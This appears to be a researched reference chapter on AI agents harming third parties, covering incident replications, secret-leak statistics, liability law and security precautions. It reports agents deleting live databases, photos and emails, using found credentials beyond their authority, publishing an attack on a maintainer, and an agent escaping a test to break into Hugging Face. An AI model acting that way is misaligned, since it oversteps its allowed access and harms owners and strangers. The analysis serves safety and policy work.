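An agent that ignored every hidden instruction would get a perfect score on InjecAgent, but it could still delete a live database it had mistaken for a test copy. InjecAgent was built to measure resistance to attackers, so this is a problem only if people treat a good score as evidence of general safety. To test for mistakes like those at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, developers would have to vary ordinary conditions, such as what a credential permits or which system a settings file points to.

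Wang, Alam and colleagues have begun rebuilding reported incidents offline, each in two versions that differ only in the hazard the report blamed. In their version of the Replit case, an agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's tests use the live database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions but lost no records in the 15 control sessions.

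The researchers built 108 such replications. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. In the 48 replications that had no attacker, the range was 20% to 31%.

These failure rates apply only to tasks that contain a known trap. If one task in 1,000 contained such a trap and an agent fell into it a quarter of the time, the agent would cause harm once in 4,000 tasks. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, because nobody has measured how common the traps are. How often an agent falls into them also depends on the model. On 63 of the replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, while the other five models ranged from 15% to 35%.

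The same study found that 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers. Attacks make up a larger share of harmful incidents in the registry, which has 44 harmful attacks and 34 harmful safety failures among generative systems that acted. One likely reason is that Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded incidents caused by a malicious owner. Their figure is therefore more relevant to an owner who means no harm.

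### Do agents leak more secrets than people?

Leaked credentials are one of the few harms for which researchers have compared agents with people. According to a widely quoted GitGuardian figure, commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public commits in general. But monthly figures in GitGuardian's full report show that the rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people.

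GitGuardian's yearly rate of 3.2% is higher than its peak monthly rate of 3.1%. A yearly average can't exceed the highest month, so GitGuardian probably counted differently in the two analyses.

The size of the commits may explain much of the gap. For much of 2025, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as people's, so twice as many leaks per commit is roughly the same rate per line. GitGuardian attributes the later decline to better models or changes in how people use them.

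The comparison also depends on knowing which commits AI wrote. GitGuardian identified Claude Code's work by a line naming it as co-author, which developers can switch off. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tried to recognize agents' commits without such signatures, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. At the thresholds they chose, only a third of the commits their best detector flagged were agents' work. Researchers therefore can't reliably remove unsigned AI work from the "human" group. If agents do leak more, the AI work left in that group makes the difference look smaller than it is.

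*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found the opposite overall result in pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Text that looked like a password or key written into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. More than half of the agents' sampled pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, whose rate was 0.5%. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that was only about 8 of 241 pull requests, and its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's. Kraishan searched for suspicious patterns and did not confirm that any of the matches were working credentials.

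*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that vibe-coded commits introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the human rate. The study counted flaws that a scanner found in the code, not leaked secrets, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement.

These studies don't support a general claim that agents leak secrets more often than people. In mid-2025, Claude Code's commits leaked secrets more often than human commits, partly because they were larger, but the gap had closed by the end of that year. The risk to third parties, however, depends on the total number of leaks. If an agent lets a developer publish three times as many commits, three times as many secrets leak even at the human rate.

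### The case for calling them low-stakes

An owner who expects the next run to harm nobody is almost certainly right. Claude Code contributed to roughly 7.8 million public commits in 2025, according to GitGuardian. The Agent Incident Registry lists 34 harmful safety failures by generative systems over more than four years. Even if a thousand more went unrecorded for each one listed, there would be fewer than one failure for every 200 of those commits. The comparison is crude because a commit is not a task, but the commit count also understates agent activity, since it leaves out every other agent, every private project and everything Claude Code did in 2026. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring covered tens of millions of coding runs over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

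A fair assessment also compares agents with people doing the same work. People were leaking passwords long before they used agents, and GitGuardian finds at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories and 32.2% of companies' internal ones.

Much of the harm falls on the owner. Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue in *Owner-Harm* that safety tests concentrate on agents that help criminals hurt others and neglect agents that hurt whoever deployed them. They define owner-harm as an outcome that at least one of the agent's actions helped cause and that leaves the owner worse off than before. Their eight categories include leaked credentials, destroyed files and actions the owner never authorized.

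Several incidents in personal deployments caused serious losses, but mainly to the agents' owners. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a user's desktop. An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta, who could not stop it from her phone. Data loss is also the most common harm in the study by Wang, Alam and colleagues. It occurred in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents, while disclosure of data occurred in 10.

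Zhang and Jiang's paper can't show how often the owner is the only victim. It doesn't count who was harmed across a sample of incidents, and its definition of owner-harm includes cases where other people were harmed too. The PocketOS case qualifies because the company was worse off after its agent deleted the database, but the rental businesses were also worse off. Zhang and Jiang say the deployer "bore the harm" in Meta's forum incident, but they don't count the users whose data unauthorized staff could open. In another of their examples, an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's rules did not allow. The airline paid only because a tribunal ordered it to, and otherwise the customer would have borne the loss.

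The case for the low-stakes assumptions is therefore good for typical runs but weaker for the rare bad ones. It also assumes that harm to strangers is rare, not just hard to see. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that was testing what it could do on a booking service when it removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That person had no connection with the agent or its owner, and someone in the same position might never find out why they had lost their turn.

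### What would give a rate?

To estimate how often personal deployments harm third parties, researchers would need a random sample of runs, including uneventful ones, and a record of what happened to other people afterward. *AgentLogs* (2026) provides part of this in a public dataset of agents' sessions on GitHub, which includes failed sessions and covers 28.5 million tool uses. But nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot, which runs in the cloud rather than on a developer's laptop. The logs also show what the agent did but not whether anyone else later lost data because of it.

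The sample would have to be large. If researchers followed up 30,000 random runs and found no harm to an outsider, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million such runs. Researchers could reduce the work by checking more of the runs in which an agent could publish, send or delete something, and then adjusting for how common those runs are.

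For each harmful run, they would also need to record who was harmed, how many people, whether anyone could undo the harm, and what the agent's credentials allowed. Public reports rarely include these details. In the registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how any safeguards performed, and the agent's tool access is unknown for all 487. There is also too little information on reversibility to analyze it. The registry therefore can't show which of the low-stakes assumptions failed most often.

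Companies that run the affected services could supply some of the missing data. A cloud provider such as Railway knows how many customers ask it to restore deleted data, and could ask them whether an agent deleted it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that rules requiring companies to report incidents are beginning to appear. Such rules would reduce the dependence on news coverage but still leave gaps. Commercial aviation has an international system for investigating accidents, but according to figures in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, only 57% of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

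## Who answers for the harm?

The people who came to collect rental cars after PocketOS lost its database had no agreement with PocketOS, with the maker of its coding agent, or with its cloud provider. They couldn't have backed up the bookings or limited the token that the agent found. PocketOS's founder had at least chosen the tools and could have checked what the token allowed.

Owners usually accept terms before an agent starts work. Claude Code's users, for instance, accept responsibility in a dialog for running it without checks. That can settle who pays between the owner and Anthropic, but it can't remove a stranger's claim, because the stranger never agreed to it. Owners also benefit from the risks they take. Alexey Grigorev combined two projects to save a few dollars a month, but the learners who lost their course platform for a day didn't share in the savings.

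The rental businesses had no say over the agent, but they had a contract with PocketOS and could have asked about its backups before signing. They may be able to claim under that contract, although software companies often cap their liability. Customers of the rental businesses would have to claim from those businesses, or show that a company they had never dealt with owed them a duty of care.

### Where the cost could fall

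The best reason to hold the owner responsible is that the owner chose the agent's task, its accounts and how closely to supervise it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much as companies already answer for the work of their human staff. But some owners could not have known about the danger. Grok Build, for example, uploaded users' whole repositories regardless of their privacy settings. Many owners also couldn't pay for the harm. A hobbyist whose agent erases the records of a hundred businesses might lose everything and still leave most of them uncompensated.

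If the owner is an employee using an agent for work, the employer is a stronger candidate. It benefits from the work, can buy insurance and can decide which agents may run on its laptops. Courts in many countries already hold employers responsible for what employees do in the course of their jobs. The employer's best objection is that it can't control agent use it can't see. Most of the images that Glow found, for example, were in employees' personal accounts.

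The maker of the agent tool can protect every user with one change. If Claude Code stopped saving passwords in its approval rules, owners wouldn't have to remember to check the file for them. The maker also hears about failures from many customers, while each owner sees only a few. But the maker doesn't know which credentials an owner has left on a laptop or who relies on the owner's software. A volunteer project that had to pay for every such mistake might close.

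The model provider can train the model to make fewer mistakes, and it often has the most money. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find and fix risks before release. That argument has some force in the PocketOS case, since Anthropic had already seen its model acquire credentials aggressively in testing. But the same model runs inside thousands of tools with different permissions, and a provider liable for all of them would have to pay for harm that resulted from decisions it did not make.

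A hosting platform can sometimes stop a mistake whatever caused it. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, protects customers from mistakes by people as well as by agents. But a platform can't easily tell an unwise instruction from a deliberate one, and customers would not want it to question every deletion.

For published text, *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a traditional distinction between carriers, such as phone companies, which are not responsible for what customers say, and publishers, such as newspapers, which choose their words. The website that carried MJ Rathbun's article looked more like a carrier, at least until somebody complained.

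No single party should answer for the harm in every case, because a different party could most easily have prevented it each time. Grigorev could have kept his projects separate, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and xAI could have uploaded less. A stranger can't be expected to work this out before making a claim. It would be fairer to let the stranger recover the full amount from any party at fault and leave those parties to divide the cost. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. Its drawback is that a rich vendor may pay for a careless owner who has no money, and then charge careful owners more.

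### When everybody was careful

Most claims of this kind would rest on negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing strangers a loss of $50,000, so the expected loss is $500. A precaution that costs $100 reduces the chance to 0.2%, and the expected loss to

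0.002 × $50,000 = $100 a year.

An owner who skips the precaution is probably negligent, because $100 would have prevented an average of $400 in harm. If the owner takes the precaution and the harm still happens, which has a 0.2% chance, the strangers bear the whole $50,000 because the owner was careful.

Under strict liability, the owner would pay even without fault, which also affects whether the owner runs the agent at all. If the agent is worth only $60 a year to the owner after the cost of the precaution, running it does more harm than good, because strangers lose $100 on average. A careful owner would still run it under a negligence rule. Strict liability would give that owner a reason to stop, if the victims can find the owner and the owner can pay.

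The argument against strict liability is that it could also discourage useful agents. A volunteer who repairs other people's software for free would have to pay for any harm despite getting little of the benefit.

### California and the American courts

California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has also barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's text covers hobbyists who use agents as well as businesses, although *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, from the privacy group EPIC, describes it as a rule for businesses.

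The law is narrower than it may sound. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the excuse had worked, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their claim. Its example of a failed attempt came from Canada, where a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, one of its own customers, $812.02 even though the airline had called its chatbot a "separate legal entity."

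The enacted text expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Industry groups had feared that the bill would bar any evidence about how an AI system behaved. If Shambaugh sued the anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun in California, the owner could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but could argue that nobody would have expected an agent that fixes scientific software to attack a volunteer.

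The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle to judge foreseeability because autonomous systems can behave in ways that nobody foresaw. But each well-publicized incident makes it harder for the next owner to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. After the PocketOS incident, for example, an owner can hardly claim that nobody could have imagined an agent using a forgotten token.

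The most important American ruling on agents in 2026 concerned access, not damage. Amazon had obtained an order that kept Perplexity's AI browser from acting on Amazon's site for customers. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges considered Amazon unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, or its California counterpart. In their view, the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. In September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

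This protects the companies that make agents and may expose the people who use them. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get them a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. An American court following the Ninth Circuit might treat such a user as the person who accessed the system. It would still have to decide whether the user did so intentionally, as the federal law generally requires.

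The ruling may not extend to more independent agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that no earlier decision had settled the issue and that the court ruled on the facts before it. One of those facts was that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). MJ Rathbun, by contrast, apparently worked with very little direction.

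In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for harmful output in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the answers. According to Schneier, the court treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities." The same reasoning might apply to a firm whose agent posts false claims on the firm's website, but an agent carrying out a task differs from a search summary. No published ruling appears to have decided whether the owner of a personal agent must compensate a stranger for the agent's mistake.

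The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Until Congress acts, people harmed by someone else's agent have to rely on general rules that courts have hardly applied to agents.

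### Europe's new product rules

While California's AB 316 only removes a defense, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people a claim. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of carelessness. Under a May 2026 correction, it covers products that first reach the market after December 8, 2026, so no agent was subject to it as of December 5. Courts will probably have to decide when an update to an older agent counts as a new product.

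In a September 2024 copy of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the recitals, which explain what lawmakers intended, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, even if customers only reach the system over the internet. A company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model inside a coding agent looks like such a component, so the model provider and the tool maker might both have to pay.

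Several of the rules help people who know nothing about the product that harmed them. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must also presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes the injured person, or pay less because somebody else, such as the agent's owner, was also at fault.

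It is still unclear when an agent's mistakes make it defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. An agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone seems to fail that test, but one that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions might pass, particularly if its maker had warned of such mistakes.

The directive's larger weakness is that it covers few kinds of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally.

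| What happens to the outsider | Is there a claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A private person's photographs are gone for good | Yes, if a defective commercial product caused the loss |
| The photographs come back from a free backup | Probably not, because there is no material loss |
| A rental business loses its bookings | No, because it is a company and the data are professional |
| A traveler loses a morning at the rental counter | No, if the only loss is time or money |
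| Somebody's medical details become public | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| A hostile article makes its subject ill | Possibly, for a medically recognized psychological injury |

Most of the third parties in the incidents described earlier would get nothing. The clearest claim belongs to someone like the user whose agent removed 15 years of family photographs, but that user is the owner, not a third party. The exclusion of professional data is especially broad because it applies even if the person also uses the data privately. Lawmakers said the aim was to avoid too many lawsuits.

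The rules also exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the recipe program's developer gives it away as a hobby and an agent's faulty release destroys users' files, those users have no claim against the developer under the directive. If a company builds the program into a product it sells, the company can be liable for the fault. That makes sense, because the company earns money from the program and could have tested it. The exemption ends if the developer charges for the program, or takes users' personal data in exchange for it and uses that data for more than improving the program's security or compatibility.

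People who are harmed can still bring a claim under national negligence law, which is older and harder to use. They would normally have to use it to claim against the owner of a personal deployment, because the owner is usually a user rather than a manufacturer.

### When a private person becomes responsible for data

Leaks fall mainly under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity" with no connection to work or business. An owner whose agent sorts a family address book is therefore exempt, although a company that provides the means for handling the data is still subject to the rules.

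The exemption ends when the owner publishes the data for anyone to see. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) concerned Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish. On her home computer, she had made web pages that described 18 colleagues, mostly their work and hobbies, and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The court held that this was not a purely personal activity because the pages were accessible to "an indefinite number of people", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

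Lindqvist's case arose under an older law, but Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist* concludes that the reasoning also applies to the GDPR. If so, an owner can lose the exemption through a single public repository. But Lindqvist put the pages online herself, so courts may still have to decide how to treat an owner who never asked the agent to publish anything. An agent that an employee uses at work never qualifies for the exemption, whether it publishes or not.

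The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for some of the privacy harm that the product rules leave out. It protects living individuals but not companies, so in Glow's case of the leaked billing records, it could protect any customers whose names were visible, but not the utility's own figures.

### Finding the owner

A right to compensation is of little use to someone who can't find out whom to sue. The owner of MJ Rathbun came forward, but only anonymously. Under the EU's product rules, the three-year period for starting a case doesn't begin until the injured person knows, or should know, who is liable. This can give people more time to search, but it doesn't help if they never identify who is liable.

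*Who Owns This Agent?*, a proposal by Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), traces the problem to a split in the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose account paid for the model. The model's vendor has the account records but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. Even large companies have had this difficulty. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face could not identify the source from the attack itself, and the source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

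Under the proposal, a victim would report the agent to an authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body would place distinctive text where the agent was likely to read it. The vendor would search its records from around that time for the text, and could then warn the account holder, suspend the account or respond to a legal demand for the holder's name.

In the safety failures this reference covers, the owner usually has no reason to hide, so the simplest version may be enough. When the researchers tested the search without evasion, it found every reference code they had placed in a conversation. But ordinary processing of web pages sometimes removed a code before it reached the model.

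Finding owners who try to hide requires a less exact search, which produces false matches. At one setting, the method identified 96.4% of the marked conversations but also matched 1.5% of unrelated ones. If 100,000 unrelated sessions were active at the time, that would be 1,500 false matches. A stricter setting would reduce that number to 200 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose a ranked list for people to review rather than an automatic penalty.

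The proposal does not cover models that run entirely on the owner's equipment, because no vendor has a record of those sessions. It also depends on the agent reading something new, so it can't help a victim who discovers the damage after the owner has switched the agent off. And the account holder isn't always the person responsible, because thieves steal AI keys.

Vendors would have to keep what users send to their models, at least for a while, and search it when someone else complains. This would reduce privacy even for users who have harmed nobody. The person requesting the search would not see unrelated conversations, and Chocron and colleagues want every request authorized, recorded and open to audit. A vendor that has promised some customers not to keep their data can't search it later. Requiring vendors to keep this data would make harmful agents easier to trace, but it would also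 create a larger store of private material that could leak.

### Whose risks companies disclose

Liability may also affect what companies tell the public. Companies listed in the United States must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to a stranger belongs there only if it could cost the company money, for example through a lawsuit.

*Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after them. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The comparison favors the companies because it counts a general warning about inaccurate AI as disclosure, even if the company never mentioned the incident.

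Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. An agent's accidental deletion would count as a system failure, so companies are relatively likely to warn about it. Coverage has also improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

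But a company can warn of a failure without mentioning the other people it harms. The study found 383 disclosed incidents in the category that includes AI safety problems and system failures. For 245 of them (64%), the relevant passages named only the company as harmed. If customers lost data, for example, such a passage might mention only the revenue the company could lose.

This pattern is consistent with companies disclosing harm when somebody can make them pay for it. The study can't establish that, because it measured what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. If this explanation is right, stronger liability would lead listed companies to disclose more of the harm done to outsiders in their filings.

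Disclosure to investors would do little to reveal harm from personal deployments, because a hobbyist has no investors to warn. The study doesn't count someone who uses AI privately as a deployer. Of the 9,001 incidents that the researchers first collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. The comparison also excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies.

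## Which precautions keep mistakes from reaching others?

Preventing a mistake from reaching other people is better for them than compensation, which comes only after the harm and only if they can find someone to pay. Most precautions that can do this are ordinary security practices, and each supports one or two of the low-stakes assumptions but does little for the rest. There is little evidence of how well they work, because incident reports seldom record whether a safeguard was present, let alone whether it worked.

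### Sandboxes and separate accounts

A sandbox mainly restores limits on what an agent can reach. If the recipe program's developer runs the agent in a container that holds only that project, neither the agent nor an infected package it installs there can open the developer's tax records or their employer's cloud login. Separate accounts do the same online. If the agent's GitHub account has access to only one repository, the agent can't change the others.

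Gemini's confinement to the project's folder stopped almost a quarter of the malicious searches in the 2025 Nx attack. There seems to be no comparable figure for how often sandboxes keep agents' own mistakes from harming third parties.

A separate account also protects less than it appears to if the agent can reach other credentials. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, warns that an agent may find keys in settings files, logs and open sessions that let it do more than its own limited account allows. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such keys, but the PocketOS deletion did happen this way. The sandbox therefore has to be free of leftover credentials.

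Even a clean sandbox doesn't restrict what an agent sends through the connections it needs. For example, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, after he rejected its code. The main drawback of a sandbox is irritation, since the owner has to copy files in, log in again, and work out why something runs on the laptop but not in the container.

### Least privilege

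In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that every program and user work with only the privileges the job requires. This principle of least privilege is the basis of limited authority. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits an agent that makes mistakes as well as one that an attacker has misled.

Limiting permissions to what a task needs is easiest when the job is fixed. An airline can list what a clerk needs to make and cancel reservations. But a developer who asks an agent to fix how a recipe program reads fractions doesn't yet know whether the fault is in one file, in a library or in the data from the recipe service. To list the exact permissions in advance, the developer would have to do much of the investigation they wanted the agent to do, so they grant everything the agent might need.

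*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege is both more important and harder to achieve for agents, because their usefulness depends on flexibility. It also points out that, besides choosing an agent's tools, an owner may have to limit when the agent uses each tool, what the tool acts on, how much data it returns, and what the agent may pass to a helper agent. For example, an owner can allow an agent to send email with a single setting, but whether an email harms a stranger depends on its recipient and attachment.

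Excess permissions also last because an agent works normally with them, so nobody notices. If it had too few, it would stop and report an error. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites research in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that make up release pipelines, had more permissions than they needed. The paper adds that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

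A program can try to predict which permissions an agent needs from the wording of each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on invented office tasks. Weighted by risk, limits based on department removed 27.9% of permissions, and adding limits based on the task removed 84.4%. However, about 21% of tasks then lacked a permission they needed. An owner whose agent got stuck on one task in five would be strongly tempted to restore the old settings.

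### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Owners can apply least privilege most easily to credentials, because the service enforces the limit whatever the agent does. But they first need to find out what each key permits. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) looked for working keys on about ten million websites. One key belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters, which many manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer told the researchers that the key could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it gave full access.

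The researchers found 119 working GitHub keys, which together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Each key gave access to about 82 repositories on average, although one gave access to 3,496. Limiting each key to a single repository would have prevented it from exposing any others.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen key works. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, it will work for another 45 days on average if it lasts 90 days, but only 30 minutes if it lasts an hour. This protects well against forgotten keys and slow thieves, but it does little against an agent's own mistake, since the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds. An owner who can choose only one limit should therefore usually choose narrow scope.

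Short token lifetimes also annoy people. The news article *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing* describes developers' frustration at having to replace npm tokens every 90 days or less and then update the systems that use them.

### Publishing without a stored token

A package registry can avoid this trouble by checking which pipeline is publishing instead of asking for a stored token. npm's *Trusted publishers* and PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, from the main registry for Python software, describe the same basic method:

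1. The developer tells the registry once which repository and which pipeline file may publish the package.
2. When that pipeline runs, the service hosting it, such as GitHub, issues a signed statement of which repository and file the run belongs to.
3. The registry verifies the signature and compares the statement with the developer's settings.
4. If they match, the registry accepts the release using a credential that soon expires.

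The laptop then holds no publishing token for an agent to find or a worm to steal. But old tokens keep working until the developer revokes them or tells npm to refuse tokens for that package. Cline's intruder used a token the company had failed to revoke.

This method limits authority again but does not provide timely notice. The registry verifies where a release came from but does not check the quality of the code. If an agent introduces a mistake into the main copy of the recipe program and the pipeline publishes it automatically, npm will accept the faulty version.

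It also doesn't help when an attacker controls the pipeline itself. In the TanStack case of May 2026, attackers obtained one of the short-lived credentials during a run and published infected packages under TanStack's genuine identity, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software. This happened even though npm's manual says that these credentials "cannot be extracted or reused".

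This method can be set up only for a package that already exists on npm, so it doesn't cover a first release. It also works only with certain hosted pipelines, and a misspelled file name during setup causes no error until the developer tries to publish.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion and backups make an agent's mistakes reversible again. With delayed deletion, a service hides the data at once but erases it only after a set time, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows, so the owner has time to notice the mistake. A backup can help even after that, as long as the agent can't delete it too.

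Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended protections that need two keys, held separately, so that no single accident can defeat them. For backups, this means the credential that can erase live data should give no control over the backups. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as its database, so one request deleted both.

How often the owner makes backups also affects outsiders. If a rental company's software makes a backup every night and an agent deletes the database at a random time, the company loses 12 hours of bookings on average. The owner should also practice restoring a backup, because customers may otherwise have to wait while someone learns how.

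There seem to be no published figures on how many deletions such delays have allowed people to reverse. The delays take up storage space and keep data that somebody may have had a good reason to want deleted. Neither precaution can take back a sent email, a published screenshot or a hostile article.

### How fast strangers find a leaked key

Replacing a leaked key is the closest an owner can come to undoing the leak. Canceling the old key makes every copy of it useless, whereas deleting the file that contained it leaves any other copies working. The new key lets the owner's programs keep running.

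Owners who accidentally make a private repository public have very little time to react. In Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), a company building a product to monitor repositories put a working cloud key in each of 75 private repositories, then made the repositories public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first stranger tried a key after six minutes, and peternovakdev, who ran the experiment, later said that most first attempts came after about eight. Making the repositories private again didn't help, because one visitor kept checking the captured keys for another day.

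A researcher at SANS ISC, a center that monitors internet attacks, also saw strangers test keys within minutes of their appearing on GitHub. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, data was first stolen five minutes after an AI agent began searching for keys, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article that GitGuardian sponsored.

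Owners respond far more slowly. Demir and colleagues found that keys stayed on websites for an average of 12 months. They then emailed the operators and watched what happened.

| Time after the first warning | Exposed keys still on websites | Keys that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| About six months | 1,019 | 660 |

In two weeks the number of exposed keys fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Some operators may have judged a key harmless or found it hard to replace, and others probably thought removing it was enough. The number of exposed keys later rose again, which the researchers attribute to accidental re-exposure.

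Removing leaked credentials from a repository isn't enough, partly because other people may already have copied it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) followed 107 repositories whose owners had removed leaked credentials after a warning, and found the same credentials in more than 50 copies made by other people.

Specialists can be slow too. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had put the agency's cloud keys in a public repository. The keys worked for about 48 hours after the repository came down, according to VPNCentral's *CISA contractor-linked GitHub leak exposed AWS GovCloud credentials and internal secrets*, which relays that reporting. That is about 360 times the eight minutes in Codatus' test.

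Given these speeds, secret scanning is most useful before publication. A scanner that checks each change on the laptop can stop a key from being published, while a warning the next morning can only prompt the owner to replace it. A clean result doesn't prove that no secrets are present, because scanners miss many passwords and most can't read screenshots. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the exposures in websites' JavaScript appeared only in the finished files that build tools produced, so a scan of the source code could miss them.

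### Waiting before installing new versions

With a waiting period, the installation program ignores any version released less than, say, seven days ago. This gives other people time to notice an infected release before it reaches the owner's machine. It helps catch strangers' mistakes and attacks in time, but not the owner's own mistakes.

Infected versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to language models, were available for 46 minutes in March 2026. Willison (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes one of these downloads, in which a coding agent working on a machine-learning experiment updated the project's libraries on its own and installed an infected version. The company's security monitoring didn't cover the experiment, and people discovered the infection only because the computer was unusually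 busy. Waiting more than an hour after a new version's release before installing it would have prevented the infection.

*Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, a security engineer, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. That supports the usual choice of a seven-day wait, but ten well-known cases are a small sample, and it can't include undiscovered attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default before proposing a new release. GitHub believes this delay would have filtered out most of the attacks in a review of 21 incidents, but concedes that waiting does little against a fault that stays hidden for longer.

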